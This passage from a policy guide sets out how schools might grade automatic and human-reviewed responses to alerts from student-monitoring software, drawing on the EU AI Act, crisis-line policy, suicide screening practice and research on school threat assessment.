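| Inferring students' emotions from faces or voices | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |

Dropout prediction is the hardest to classify. A system like Wisconsin's doesn't grade students or admit them to a school. If a district used it only to choose whom a counsellor should meet, its provider could argue that it falls outside all four entries. If the district used the score to move a student from an academic track to a vocational one, the system would be assessing the appropriate level of education, which is one of the four entries. If the provider designed the system to steer a student's learning based on measured results, the entry on learning outcomes might also cover it.

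The clearest omission from the education list is software that scans messages for threats or self-harm. An alert from it could lead to a suspension or a police visit. The ban on inferring emotions does not cover this software either, because the European Commission's guidelines confine the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. Software that infers despair from the content of an essay is therefore not banned under this rule. The ban also has an exception for safety, which could become important for biometric systems in schools, though the Commission interprets it narrowly.

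Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. A European police force that used AI to produce a list like Pasco County's would risk breaking that ban. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts.

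The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list if they pose comparable risks in the areas the list already covers, which include education. Until it adds message monitoring, European schools that monitor messages are governed mainly by the GDPR and national education law. Because of the postponement, the Act's oversight duties will not apply even to exam supervision software before December 2027.

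## Deciding which actions may be automatic

The law leaves most practical details to schools, including which responses to an alert may be automatic, how long they may last, and what staff should do when nobody answers the phone. A school needs to settle these before the first alert arrives, because an employee woken at midnight has no time to design a procedure.

An action is automatic if it takes effect before anyone has considered the particular student. Both software and standing instructions can lead to automatic actions. If a school suspends everyone who types a threat, the suspension is automatic even if a principal signs the letter.

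### Severity, reversibility and urgency

Severity is how much the student loses. Reversibility is whether the school can fully undo the action. Urgency is how much harm could happen in the time it takes to consult someone.

An action's severity and reversibility should determine how much consultation it needs. The urgency of the danger should affect only whether that consultation happens before or after the action. If urgency could also reduce the amount of consultation, a frightening alert would make calling the police a routine step.

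A short action can still be hard to reverse. A bag search takes two minutes, but staff can't forget what they saw. Deleting a file is permanent unless someone kept a copy. Blocking access to it serves the same purpose and lets the school give it back. The photography students in Lawrence would have lost much less if the software had blocked access to their pictures instead of deleting them.

Canada's federal government sorts its automated decisions in a similar way. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives each project a score and one of four impact levels, which range from brief, reversible effects to permanent ones. The level determines which precautions a department must take. The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires departments to publish the final assessment before a system goes live and update it when the system's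 functions change. Schools could do the same, but they should rate each action rather than each product, since the same monitoring software can lead to a log entry or a police visit.

Context can make an action more severe. Losing an account for an evening matters far more the night before an essay is due than it does in August. In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations to apply the legal safeguards for automated decision-making (ADM) to everyone if they can't reliably tell whom a decision will seriously affect. Monitoring software usually lacks information about who has an essay due, so a school should treat every account lock as serious.

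### Four levels of response

The time limits below are judgements, not research findings. A district could choose others, and stricter legal duties override all of them.

| Level | Actions | Whom to consult, and when | Longest duration | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No limit on the student | Log entry; crisis line number on the screen; offer of help | Nobody beforehand; the student may decline help | Log entry: end of term, unless a person confirms a concern | A counsellor repeats the offer once |
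| 2. Brief, reversible limit | Blocked page; held file | The student, immediately afterwards; a trained employee considers any reply | 24 hours | The limit lapses, but the alert stays open |
| 3. Loss of class or account | Removal from class; locked account | The student and a counsellor before; a parent before if reachable, otherwise the same day | Removal: rest of the school day. Lock: 24 hours, renewable once after speaking to a parent | A trained deputy replaces an absent counsellor. If no parent answers, the principal may still decide. The restriction ends on time |
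| 4. Severe restriction | Police referral; search; involuntary hospital examination; suspension | The student, a parent and a counsellor before, unless the emergency exception applies | Suspension: a fixed term. Search: one search for a named object. The school can't limit what police or hospitals do | No action without the emergency exception. After a full school day of recorded calls to parents, the principal may decide without them, but must still offer the student a hearing and consult a counsellor |

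Only the actions in the first two levels may be automatic, and even these can do harm if a school uses them carelessly. A log entry can do harm if it feeds a running score such as Securly's wellness level, because that score may later help to justify a restriction. Holding a file can also harm a student. ICO's *What if we want to profile children or make automated decisions about them?* gives the example of a 16-year-old who earns money from videos and loses income when a service's software removes one. A student whose portfolio is held the day before it is due is in a similar position, so someone should be able to release a file within an hour if the student asks.

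### How published guidance compares

International guidance on children and AI mostly sets out principles. UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children* (third edition, 2025) lists ten requirements, including safety, privacy, fairness, accountability and support for children's best interests. According to CADE's *UNICEF updates guidance on AI and children amid rapid technological change*, the requirements are meant to inform public policy, regulation and corporate practice. They give a school good reasons to have a procedure, but a principal couldn't use them to work out how long an account may stay locked. Like the UNICEF guidance, a civil society statement from the 5Rights Foundation (2026) draws on the UN convention on children's rights.

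The *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) and its co-signatories, notes that children gradually gain the maturity to exercise their rights independently of adults. A school should therefore give more weight to a 17-year-old's own explanation than to a nine-year-old's, and rely less on a parent to speak for the older student.

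The ICO is much more specific. It tells organisations to avoid automated decisions about children wherever possible, and to assess the risks before profiling them. It counts human involvement as meaningful only if a person reviews every decision before it takes effect, while they can still change it, so spot checks are not enough. This guidance is stricter than British law, which has relied mainly on safeguards since February 2026, as *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) explains.

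Those safeguards are too slow for most responses to an alert. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), an organisation must answer a challenge to an automated decision within one month, or three if the request is complex. A student who challenged a two-day account lock could get an answer long after the lock ended.

Education rules are better at setting deadlines, but they usually cover only removal from school. Washington State lets schools impose an "emergency expulsion" if a student's presence poses an immediate and continuing danger to others or threatens serious disruption. Under the Washington State Legislature's *WAC 392-400-515*, the school must try to explain the expulsion to the parents as soon as reasonably possible and must send written notice within 24 hours. *WAC 392-400-510* also requires a report to the superintendent within 24 hours.

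### Whether a restriction lapses or persists

A restriction can lapse at a fixed time unless a person renews it, or persist until a person reviews it. When staff are ill, busy or on holiday, a restriction that persists may keep a student restricted only because nobody was available to review it, while one that lapses ends whatever protection it gave the school.

Suppose the invented district's software raises 339 alerts, 40 of them correct, and each one locks an account. Staff never review a tenth of the alerts. If unreviewed locks stay in place, about 30 students who are in no danger are locked out indefinitely. If those locks expire instead, about four students who are in danger get their accounts back. A lock probably does little to protect those four, and it may cut them off from a friend or teacher they would have written to, so letting unreviewed locks expire is clearly the better default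 here.

The alert should not lapse, because otherwise a district could clear its backlog by leaving alerts unanswered. When the 24 hours run out, the student regains the account, but the alert goes to a named senior employee, who must record what they did about it.

Some restrictions should persist because ending them could cause serious, irreversible harm. If the software quarantines a file that may be a sexual image of a child, the school should not release it just because nobody has reviewed it. The school should set a deadline for the review, such as the end of the same school day, and tell the student whom to contact. A web filter that blocks a listed site for everyone can also stay in place. The ICO similarly says that software that only applies a simple rule set by a person is not making its own decision about anyone.

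After ten school days, a school in Washington must either end an emergency expulsion or convert it into ordinary discipline, with notice and a fair procedure. Days already served count towards the new punishment. But ten school days is two weeks of lessons, which is far too long to spend checking whether an alert was right.

### The emergency exception

The emergency exception should be broad enough that staff don't hesitate when a student is dying, but narrow enough that they don't use it for every alert that worries them.

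Counsellors for the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the American national crisis line, have to judge whether someone they can't see is in imminent danger. School staff reading an alert are in much the same position. The *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, the 988 Lifeline's supplemental guide for crisis centres, defines a risk as imminent if the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future unless someone acts. Crisis centre staff may conclude this if the person wants and intends to die and is capable of acting on that intent. Another person's report of this desire, intent and capability can be enough.

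A school could adapt this test to cover violence as well as suicide. The exception would apply if a person had read or heard evidence of all three of the following:

- an intention to cause serious physical harm;
- the means to do it;
- a time so close that consultation would probably come too late.

An attempt already under way would be enough by itself to justify automatic action. A risk score, a "Critical" label or a matched keyword never would be, and neither would disruption, even though it can justify immediate removal under *Goss*.

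A student may have the means of suicide without mentioning them, so the test needs to be weaker for a visit whose only purpose is to check whether the student is safe. It should be enough that a trained person takes the student's words about suicide seriously and cannot reach anyone at home. The test applies only to severe restrictions, so telephoning a parent does not require evidence of imminent harm.

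#### Who may invoke it

The district should name the people who may invoke the exception, normally the principal and the counsellor or safeguarding lead on call. A second, more senior person should be available to approve the decision. The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires crisis centres to have a supervisor available at all hours. Under the policy, counsellors should ideally get the supervisor's approval before they request emergency services, and a colleague of the same rank does not count as a supervisor.

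A vendor's reviewer should invoke the exception only if no parent and no one on the district's list answers. GoGuardian advises districts to schedule at least two staff members at all times, plus a "Last Responder" who can always answer the phone. Approval should be unnecessary only when an attempt is in progress, and anyone who learns of one should call emergency services at once.

#### The least restrictive action

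Even in an emergency, staff should choose the least restrictive action that will keep people safe. For a suicidal student, that may mean asking a parent to stay in the room and put medicines out of reach. If that isn't possible, a mobile crisis team of mental health workers who travel to the person is usually preferable to the police. The Lifeline requires its centres to find out which local alternatives exist and to seek formal agreements with mobile teams. A district could do the same over the summer.

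According to the 988 Lifeline's *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers, texters and chatters to the 988 Lifeline?*, fewer than 2% of calls to its crisis counsellors involve emergency services, and the caller agrees in over half of those cases, so fewer than 1% of calls lead to a dispatch without consent. In Polk County, Florida, about one Gaggle alert in seven led to an involuntary hospitalization. The groups differ because Lifeline callers have chosen to seek help and Gaggle had already filtered the Polk alerts. Still, a gap this large suggests that some of the Polk students could have stayed safe at home if someone trained had talked to them first.

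#### Consultation afterwards

Staff should phone the parents while help is on its way, unless the alert suggests that a parent is the danger. They should consult the student, a parent and a counsellor within 24 hours, including at weekends. If they miss that deadline, any restriction that the school controls should end. The Lifeline reviews every dispatch of emergency services, ideally within 72 hours. In each review, the staff involved and a supervisor ask whether a less invasive approach would have kept the person safe.

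Crisis centres must also confirm that emergency services reached the person, and their policies must cover what to do if help did not arrive. Schools need an equivalent rule for calling responders off. In Baltimore County, the safety staff had cancelled the alert before the police arrived, but nobody told the officers.

### Three invented alerts

#### A suicidal search at 10 p.m.

A 15-year-old uses a school laptop to search for a painless way to die. The software blocks the results and shows a crisis line number, which it can do without waiting for a person. A vendor's reviewer then reads the search and phones the district's on-call counsellor. GoGuardian reports in a sales sheet that its specialists take under three and a half minutes on average to receive an alert, review it and start contacting people on the district's list.

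The counsellor phones the student's mother, who goes to her daughter's room and stays with her. The counsellor then asks the student whether she has thought about suicide in the past few days and whether she has done anything to harm herself today, the two questions that the Lifeline requires in every conversation. If the student has taken something, her mother calls an ambulance. If the student has had thoughts of suicide but has no plan, and her mother will stay close, she needs no restriction. The counsellor meets her the next morning.

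If the mother doesn't answer, the counsellor tries the other emergency contacts and the student herself for 20 minutes. The search suggests that she may want to die, but it doesn't show intent or means. If the alert also includes a goodbye to a friend and a mention of pills beside her bed, the full exception applies and the counsellor should send help without waiting the 20 minutes. If the alert contains nothing more, the weaker test applies, and the counsellor asks a mobile crisis team to visit or, where there isn't one, asks the police for a welfare check only.

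A district can't assume that its vendor will follow this order. GoGuardian's reviewers never phone parents. Schools can turn on an after-hours email to parents, according to GoGuardian's *Parent guardian communication resources*, but a parent may not read it until morning. GoGuardian's *24/7 letter template* shows that the company can mark its review of an alert as complete even when it couldn't reach staff, so the district has to decide what happens next.

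Gaggle has described two after-hours procedures. On one web page, Gaggle says it notifies the local authorities of imminent threats and tells the district the next business day. In a January 2026 press release, Gaggle (2026) described an AfterHours service whose crisis counsellors contact the parent instead, and school staff are told the next school day. The newer version is much closer to the table, although it leaves out the school's own counsellor, who may know the student. A district should check which version its contract provides.

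#### A violent joke in an unsent draft

A 14-year-old types that he will blow up the gym if he has to run laps again, then deletes the sentence without sending it. The software has still captured it. Because he sent nothing, there is no message to hold or block, and the only automatic steps are a log entry and an alert.

The sentence threatens serious harm, but nothing in it suggests that the boy has explosives or has chosen a time. The emergency exception therefore does not apply, and the school may not suspend him or call the police before consulting. The alert is still fairly urgent because he will be back at school in the morning. The principal and a counsellor read the surrounding text that afternoon, and the counsellor phones the boy and his father. If both explain the sentence as a joke about PE and nothing contradicts them, the counsellor closes the case and the log entry expires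 at the end of term.

If nobody answers, the counsellor meets the student before his first lesson. The principal may keep him out of class for the rest of that day if the conversation leaves real doubt, but not simply because his father was at work. If the draft had named Friday's assembly and his uncle's gun, the exception would apply, and the principal should call the police at once and the father straight afterwards. In a state like Tennessee, where schools must immediately report threats of mass violence, the principal may also have to report a less specific threat before finishing the consultation.

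#### A high misconduct score with no recent event

If software gives a 16-year-old a score of 87 out of 100 for likely misconduct, but he hasn't broken a rule or written anything worrying this term, the score can't justify even a brief restriction on him. Nothing has happened, so waiting doesn't make anything worse.

A counsellor may look into what produced the score and offer the student help. If the cause is a run of absences, the counsellor can ask about them without mentioning misconduct. If the student declines help, the matter ends there. The counsellor should not pass the score to the student's teachers, who might start to see ordinary lateness as a warning sign. The school should delete the score at the end of term. Staff would open a new case for any new conduct and judge the case on that conduct.

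Washington's existing law on threat assessment follows the same principle. According to the Washington State House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis SSB 5956* (2026), a student's behaviour, rather than demographics or personal characteristics, must prompt the assessment. A score built from family income and old records would not meet that condition.

### Whether consultation costs lives

If a district waits for a parent to answer before calling the police, a student whom an immediate call would have saved may die. Vibrant Emotional Health, which runs the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, acknowledges in *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention that may involve police?* (2022) that involuntary hospitalization can do harm and that there are doubts about how well a police response prevents suicide. It still keeps intervention without consent as a last resort,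 partly because research indicates that suicidal people are typically ambivalent about dying.

The emergency exception answers much of the objection. Education Week (2021) reported Gaggle's statement that it had saved 1,408 lives in the previous year. Gaggle based the number on reports from districts, flagged content with a "clear and definitive" suicide plan, or both, so it is a count of serious alerts, not deaths prevented. Even so, the exception lets staff act first when a message shows a clear plan for that night and the means to carry it out.

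Phoning a parent is also often the fastest way to reach a student at home. In its 2021 letter to senators, Gaggle described an alert that the principal of Keene High School received on a Friday evening while the student information system was down. The principal raced to the school with the assistant principal and the chief of police to get a paper copy of the parents' number. They reached the mother, who found her daughter about to swallow a bottle of pills. Gaggle is a vendor and chose this story, but the main delay in it came from finding the number, so on-call staff should have parents' numbers available offline.

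Some risk remains, because a student may hide both the plan and the means, and the counsellor may spend 20 minutes on the phone when every minute matters. Calling the police immediately for every alert would remove that delay, but in the invented district it would also send officers to 299 students who were in no danger, and those visits carry their own risks.

### Whether review slows harmless uses

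Bellwether has the opposite concern, that broad rules on human review also cover routine uses of AI. If a teacher must read every practice comment before a student sees it, the school loses most of the quick feedback that made the tool useful. The Oklahoma Legislature's 2026 act comes close to requiring this, since an educator or authorised employee must review AI outputs before anyone uses them in instruction, feedback, assessment or decision-making.

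The same problem would arise if a person had to approve every automatic response to an alert. If a district's filter blocks 2,000 pages a day and each review takes two minutes, the reviews would take about 67 hours of staff time every day. People with that workload soon approve everything without reading it, including the few cases that matter. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) also says that automation can make decisions faster and more consistent, which helps when the decision is to show every student the same crisis line number.

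Bellwether recommends that laws name the high-stakes decisions that must stay with a person, instead of regulating everything called AI. The four levels apply this approach to alerts. A person must review removals, account locks and severe restrictions before they take effect, while staff can check a sample of blocked pages and held files afterwards. The sample should be large enough to show repeated blocks on one student. If the filter blocks a student from reading about depression 40 times in a week, the limit is no longer brief, and a counsellor should find out what the student was looking for.

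## Consulting the counsellor and the assessment team

A principal who only asks a counsellor "Is this serious?" will learn very little. American schools already have two more careful procedures: suicide risk assessments for students who may harm themselves, and threat assessments for students who may harm others. An alert can start either procedure, but completing it requires talking to the student.

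### Keeping suicide and threats apart

Virginia required every public school to have a threat assessment team by July 2014, with members who had expertise in counselling, teaching, school administration and law enforcement. State law made these teams responsible for students who threatened to harm themselves as well as those who threatened others. Cornell and Maeng (2020), in *Student Threat Assessment as a Safe and Supportive Prevention Strategy*, report that school staff objected, and that counsellors who would normally talk to a suicidal student in confidence worried that they would have to share the details with administrators and a police officer.

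Students who threaten themselves have little in common with students who threaten others. Only 5% of 2,702 Virginia cases from 2014–15 involved a threat to both the student and someone else. Students who threatened only themselves had fewer disciplinary actions on record and seldom involved a weapon, but they were more likely to try to carry out their threat. Cornell and Maeng recommend handling these cases under a suicide protocol and giving the full team the details only if someone else is also at risk.

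A district can build this separation into its alert settings by sending suicide alerts to counsellors and alerts about threats against others to the leader of the assessment team. Polk County instead sent all alerts to a safety programme with police officers.

### What the counsellor asks a suicidal student

*Preventing Youth Suicide* (2021), a tip sheet from the National Association of School Psychologists (NASP), advises adults not to be afraid to ask about suicide, though they often worry that asking will make matters worse. It also advises them never to promise to keep warning signs secret. These signs include indirect statements, such as wishing to fall asleep and not wake up, which a keyword list could easily miss.

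The Jason Foundation's *Intervention in Schools Toolkit* (2026) includes a short form of the Columbia scale, a widely used set of screening questions. The counsellor asks whether the student has wished to be dead and whether they have thought about killing themselves. If they have, the counsellor asks whether they have thought about how, whether they intend to act and whether they have worked out a plan. The counsellor also asks every student whether they have ever done, or prepared to do, anything to end their life, and how recently.

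The answers help the counsellor decide what to do that day, but they don't produce a reliable risk level. The American School Counselor Association (ASCA) warns in its ethical standards, last revised in 2022, that levels such as low, medium and high are hard to quantify accurately. One reason is that students may play down their thoughts to escape scrutiny or to stop the counsellor from telling their parents. The standards therefore treat any assessment form as a way of gathering information. A counsellor who has to use one should not cite a low result to reassure parents.

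ASCA's *The School Counselor and Suicide Risk Assessment* (2020) goes further and advises counsellors to avoid the words "low risk" when they speak to parents. This advice fits the poor record of clinicians' own risk ratings. It also means a counsellor should not pass on a label such as Securly's "High Risk" as a finding. The counsellor can instead tell the parents what their child wrote, what the child said about it and what the parents should do that night.

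Someone must stay with the student until a parent or another responsible adult takes over. *Principals Can Help Prevent Suicide*, from the National Association of Elementary School Principals, advises staff to accompany the student even to the toilet and to tell the student what they are going to do at each step. Constant supervision is a restriction, though a short one, and the explanation helps keep it from feeling like a punishment. Under the Jason Foundation toolkit, staff then write a safety plan, plan the student's return to school and follow up.

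### When confidentiality yields

Under the ASCA standards, counsellors keep what a student tells them confidential unless the law requires disclosure or they need to disclose it to prevent "serious and foreseeable harm" to the student or others. Whether a harm qualifies depends on its nature, the student's age and development, the setting and the parents' rights. A counsellor who is unsure whether the exception applies should consult other professionals. If it does apply, the counsellor should use the least intrusive method and, where appropriate, discuss with the student how and when to disclose.

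The counsellor has much less discretion when a student may be suicidal. After consulting colleagues, the counsellor must notify the parents even if the danger seems fairly remote. Under ASCA's one exception, the counsellor contacts child protective services instead if the student gives a parent's abuse or neglect as the reason for the suicidal thoughts.

This rule is harder to apply to alerts because many are false. ASCA has in mind a counsellor who learns of a possible risk from the student, a classmate or a member of staff. A counsellor who reads a student's own statement that they want to die has learned of a risk, unlike one who receives an alert about a poetry essay. In doubtful cases, it is sensible to speak to the student the same day and then phone home if any suicidal thoughts emerge. Some students fear what a parent will do if they learn the reason for the distress, for instance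 that the student is gay. Under the standards, counsellors should consider when information would make a student unsafe, so the counsellor can tell the parent about the danger without revealing the reason.

Monitoring software can disclose confidential information about a student before the counsellor can decide who should receive it. Under the standards, counsellors should convey suicidal thoughts by phone or in person, not by email, and share such information only with the few people who need it. Many monitoring products email the flagged text to everyone on a list. A district could follow the standards more closely by limiting the email to a request that a counsellor log in or call.

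ASCA also says counsellors should avoid disciplining students directly. The principal can ask the counsellor whether the student meant the words, what support the student needs and whether a restriction would make things worse, but should not ask the counsellor to choose the punishment. The counsellor usually needs to report only a conclusion and the main reasons for it. If students learn that everything they tell a counsellor goes into a disciplinary file, they will stop talking to counsellors.

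### A threat assessment, step by step

The US Secret Service developed threat assessment to protect public figures and adapted it for schools after the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School. The central distinction in threat assessment is between making a threat and posing one. Many students who threaten violence do not intend to carry it out, and a student who is planning an attack may never threaten anyone directly.

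The Secret Service's 2018 guide for schools has the assessment team investigate the student's circumstances as well as the student's words. The team looks for a motive, unusual interest in past attacks, access to weapons, planning, and signs of despair. It asks whether other people are worried, whether the student's account matches what the student has done, and what might hold the student back, such as a trusted adult. The team also decides in advance which behaviour it must report to the police. The guide doesn't use a checklist score or a profile of the typical attacker.

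The Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines (CSTAG) turn these ideas into a decision tree. Dewey Cornell, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, led their development from 2001. Cornell (2025), in *Why Our Schools Need Behavioral Threat Assessment and How It Works*, sets out five steps:

1. Evaluate the threat. The team interviews the student, the intended victim and witnesses, and writes down the exact words. If nobody expressed an intention to harm anyone, the case is not a threat.
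2. Try to resolve it as transient. A transient threat is a joke, an exaggeration or a burst of anger that the student can explain or apologise for, leaving no intention to do harm.
3. Respond to a substantive threat, meaning one with a real intention to harm. Staff protect the intended victim, warn the victim and the parents, and look for ways to settle the conflict. They may also discipline the student.
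4. If the threat is very serious, carry out a safety evaluation, with mental health screening, a police investigation and a written safety plan.
5. Put the plan into effect, stay in contact with the student and revise the plan as needed.

The interviewer asks six questions: what happened, what exactly the student said and did, what the student meant by it, how the other person probably feels, why the student said it, and what the student will do now. Asking them would have taken a few minutes at Marana High School, where a student's family alleges that the principal suspended him without first speaking to him.

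Cornell's training example shows why the interview matters. Two students report that Ben, who is in the library, said he was going to kill Caleb.

| What the school learns | Category | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ben was talking about a video game, and Caleb confirms it | Not a threat | None needed |
| Ben was angry about taunts over a basketball game, is sorry and only wants to win the next one; witnesses agree | Transient | Settle the dispute |
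| Ben won't kill anyone but expects a fight if the taunts continue | Serious substantive | Protect and warn Caleb, and mediate |
| Ben denies saying it, but a school police officer reports that the boys belong to rival gangs and that Ben is rumoured to have a gun | Possibly very serious substantive | Take precautions at once, then carry out a full safety evaluation |

If Ben had typed the sentence, monitoring software could have raised the same alert in all four cases. The last case is also the hardest for people to judge, because it rests on a rumour and a gang label that may be wrong. The possible gun justifies immediate precautions, but the team still has to find out whether there is a gun before choosing a category.

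The guidelines don't always require anyone to consult a counsellor. The team leader, usually the administrator who handles discipline, can resolve a transient case alone. That is reasonable if the case ends with an apology, but a principal who wants to restrict the student should bring in a counsellor first.

### The randomised trial

In 2012, Cornell and two colleagues published a randomised trial of the guidelines, then called the Virginia Student Threat Assessment Guidelines. Cornell and Lovegrove (2012) describe the trial's design in *Student Threat Assessment as a Method of Reducing Student Suspensions*. One school district of about 32,000 students agreed to have 20 of its 40 schools randomly selected to receive the training first. The other 20 served as a control group and were trained a year later. Over one school year, staff identified 201 students who had made threats, 100 in the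 trained schools and 101 in the control schools.

| What happened to the student | Trained schools | Control schools | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received counselling | 56% | 25% | 3.98 |
| School held a parent conference | 75% | 55% | 2.57 |
| Long suspension | 25% | 49% | 0.35 |
| Transfer to an alternative school | 4% | 20% | 0.13 |

The University of Virginia's *VA Student Threat Assessment Guidelines Research* defines a long suspension as one of more than 10 days. The odds ratios account for the students' sex and race, the level of the school and the severity of the threat. The share of students who received counselling slightly more than doubled. The odds ratio of 3.98 is larger because it compares odds rather than probabilities.

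This randomized trial is the best evidence that consultation can change how schools treat students. Staff in the trained schools involved counsellors and parents more often and used long suspensions about half as often. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the trained schools were already more lenient. But the sample of 201 students in 40 schools is small, particularly as students in the same school share a principal. Cornell also has a financial interest in training schools to use the guidelines.

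Only seven students in the trial carried out their threats, too few for the researchers to compare the two groups and test whether the gentler response was as safe.

### Later evidence on discipline

Larger studies, none of them randomised, have mostly also linked threat assessment to fewer suspensions. Cornell and Lovegrove report that in 2010–11, the 971 Virginia schools that had adopted the guidelines gave 19% fewer long suspensions and 8% fewer short ones than 824 schools that had not. *BTAM* (Daviess, 2026), a review of the evidence on behavioural threat assessment and management, cites an exception, a 2025 survey of 121 California high schools in which greater use of threat assessment did not reduce suspensions.

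The way an assessment team works may affect how often students are suspended or arrested. Cornell and Maeng compared Virginia schools that used Cornell's guidelines with schools that followed more general state guidance. Both had teams drawn from several professions. Teams following the state guidance rated the student's risk as low, moderate, high or imminent, and the guidance included no strong recommendation on suspension. Teams using Cornell's guidelines decided whether the threat was transient and were trained to avoid removing students. Among 1,010 students in closely matched schools, those under the state guidance were 32% more likely to be suspended and 83% more likely to be arrested. Other differences between the schools may have contributed, but the result suggests that a district shouldn't expect much from a team whose main task is to assign a risk level.

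Florida adopted Cornell's guidelines in 2019, after the shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland. *Statewide Implementation of School Threat Assessment in Florida* (Maeng, 2024) analysed 23,135 cases from 2021–22. Teams judged that 18% were not threats and that 64% were transient. About 73% of the students received services and 90% stayed at their original school, but 26% received an out-of-school suspension. Staff held a parent meeting in only 45% of cases, compared with 75% in the trained schools of the trial, so requiring the procedure in every school does not ensure that staff consult parents.

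### How well teams recognise danger

About one in ten assessed threats leads to an attempted attack, usually a fight. In *Student attacks following a school threat assessment*, Kerere, Cornell and colleagues (2025) counted 1,533 attacks after 14,126 assessments in Florida, and 38 of the attacks caused serious injury. According to Daviess, students in Florida attempted an attack in about 7% of transient cases, 33% of serious cases and 30% of very serious cases.

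The categories clearly separate students by danger, but a transient threat can still be followed by an attempted attack. If 1,000 cases divided as Florida's did in 2021–22, these rates would imply about 45 attempted attacks after transient threats and 58 after substantive ones. Transient threats would account for more than 40% of the attempted attacks because there are so many of them. The comparison probably understates how well the teams judge danger, since staff took precautions in the substantive cases and may have prevented some attacks.

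In 2013, a Colorado high school student killed another student and himself after a team had rated him a low-level risk. Daviess explains that the assessment had not considered all the available information and that the safety plan did not include enough follow-up. A team should therefore reopen a transient case when something new happens, including a new alert.

Teams also make the opposite error, rating a threat as more serious than it is. Cornell and Maeng report that researchers who independently classified 148 written accounts of threats agreed with the school 70% of the time. In 28 of the 32 disagreements they examined, the school had called the threat substantive and the researchers had called it transient. Some schools may have mistaken a serious breach of the rules for a serious danger.

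### Effects by race and disability

In the randomised trial, the guidelines helped Black and white students about equally, but the comparison included only 48 white students, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

The Florida dataset is much larger. Maeng reports that schools suspended 27.0% of the Black students they assessed, 25.9% of the white students and 24.8% of the Hispanic students. They changed the placement of 11.1% of the Black students, 7.2% of the white students and 13.9% of the Hispanic students. A later analysis of about 19,000 of these students, *Behavioral Threat Assessment and Equity in Exclusionary School Discipline* (2025), found slightly higher suspension rates for Black and Hispanic students but no difference in placement changes or expulsions. In both analyses, the gaps are much smaller than those in ordinary school discipline.

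These comparisons begin after a school has decided to assess a student, so they can't detect unfairness in that decision. In Virginia, schools referred Black students for assessment at 1.3 times the rate of white students. If a monitoring product flags one group's slang more often, students in that group will still have more interviews and more files, even if the assessments are fair.

Disability makes a larger difference to who is assessed. Cornell, Kerere and colleagues (2025), in *Referral rates for school threat assessment*, found that students with disabilities accounted for 41% of 15,301 assessments. In Florida, assessed students with special education plans were less likely than others to be expelled, but results elsewhere are mixed.

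### When assessment becomes exclusion

Disability rights groups argue that threat assessment can remove students from school without the protections that apply to a suspension. The National Disability Rights Network (NDRN) says in *The Problems with Threat Assessments in Schools* that some teams have become "judge, jury, and executioner". NDRN's *Out from the Shadows* describes informal removal as repeated calls to take a child home, shortened days, or compulsory home placement with little teaching.

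The Hechinger Report's *Do protocols for school safety infringe on disability rights* follows one such case in Colorado. AJ, a 13-year-old with a traumatic brain injury, got into a fight while in a psychiatric hospital, and his school district suspended him pending a threat assessment. His mother says the team spoke to them by video for 10 minutes. The district then kept him out of in-person classes for about eight months, with less than two hours of live teaching a day on average. His paediatrician and psychiatrist asked the district to reconsider. The district said that this was not a disciplinary removal, and that it therefore did not have to review whether his disability had caused the behaviour.

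In a Maryland case, the school did hold that review and found that an 18-year-old's disability had caused his outburst. It barred him from returning anyway, because he had been judged dangerous in the threat assessment.

Supporters reply that these are abuses of the method. NASP's *Upholding Student Civil Rights and Preventing Disproportionality in Behavioral Threat Assessment* (2021) states that threat assessment is not a disciplinary process. Cornell told The Hechinger Report that schools assess students with disabilities more often because those students make more threats, and that schools with threat assessment suspend them less. Dan Stewart, a lawyer at the disability network, replied that a student whose disability leads to aggressive behaviour needs help from the special education team, not a threat assessment.

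Cornell's reply is persuasive about average outcomes but less so about the complaint of informal removal. If a school sends a student home "while we assess", the student may never appear in its suspension figures. Florida's finding that 90% of students could continue at their original school does not show how long they waited to return. The critics' cases do not show how often informal removal happens, and neither Colorado nor the federal government collects the data needed to find out.

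Schools can prevent much of the problem by counting every day that a student spends at home during an assessment as a day of removal, whatever they call it. Cornell's guidelines mention suspension during the assessment only for very serious threats, and only briefly. If a student has a disability, someone from the special education team should take part in the assessment, as New Jersey has required since 2022. The US Department of Education said that year that schools may not use threat assessments to get around disability law. According to Disability Rights California, a California school district rewrote its procedures and training after a decision by the department's civil rights office.

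### What state laws require of a team

About 85% of American schools report having a threat assessment team, according to Cornell, and most states require or encourage them. The laws differ in how much they protect the student.

Washington's law is among the more protective. Each district must have a formal process in which a team from several professions examines threatening behaviour and its circumstances, and decides whether the threat is credible and likely to be carried out. According to the Washington State House of Representatives, the law also ties the assessment to the student's behaviour, prohibits suspension or expulsion based solely on the result, and requires an intervention plan when the case warrants one.

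If the team concludes that a student is dangerous, the school therefore still needs another ground for suspension, such as what the student did. But the rule refers only to suspension and expulsion, so a district that moved a student to online lessons, as AJ's did, might argue that it had done neither.

Florida replaced Cornell's guidelines with its own model in 2024. Under that model (Florida Department of Education, 2024), every report goes first to the team's chair, who may close it without calling the team together. The principal and a district coordinator then review the decision. This saves time on obvious false alarms, but a counsellor may never see a report the chair has closed, even if the student needed help.

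### The safeguarding lead in England

*Keeping Children Safe in Education*, England's statutory guidance, requires every school to appoint a member of its senior leadership team as designated safeguarding lead, with the authority to advise staff and refer children to other agencies. The lead keeps the child protection records and is responsible for understanding the school's filtering and monitoring systems, so an alert should reach someone who can compare it with earlier concerns about the same child.

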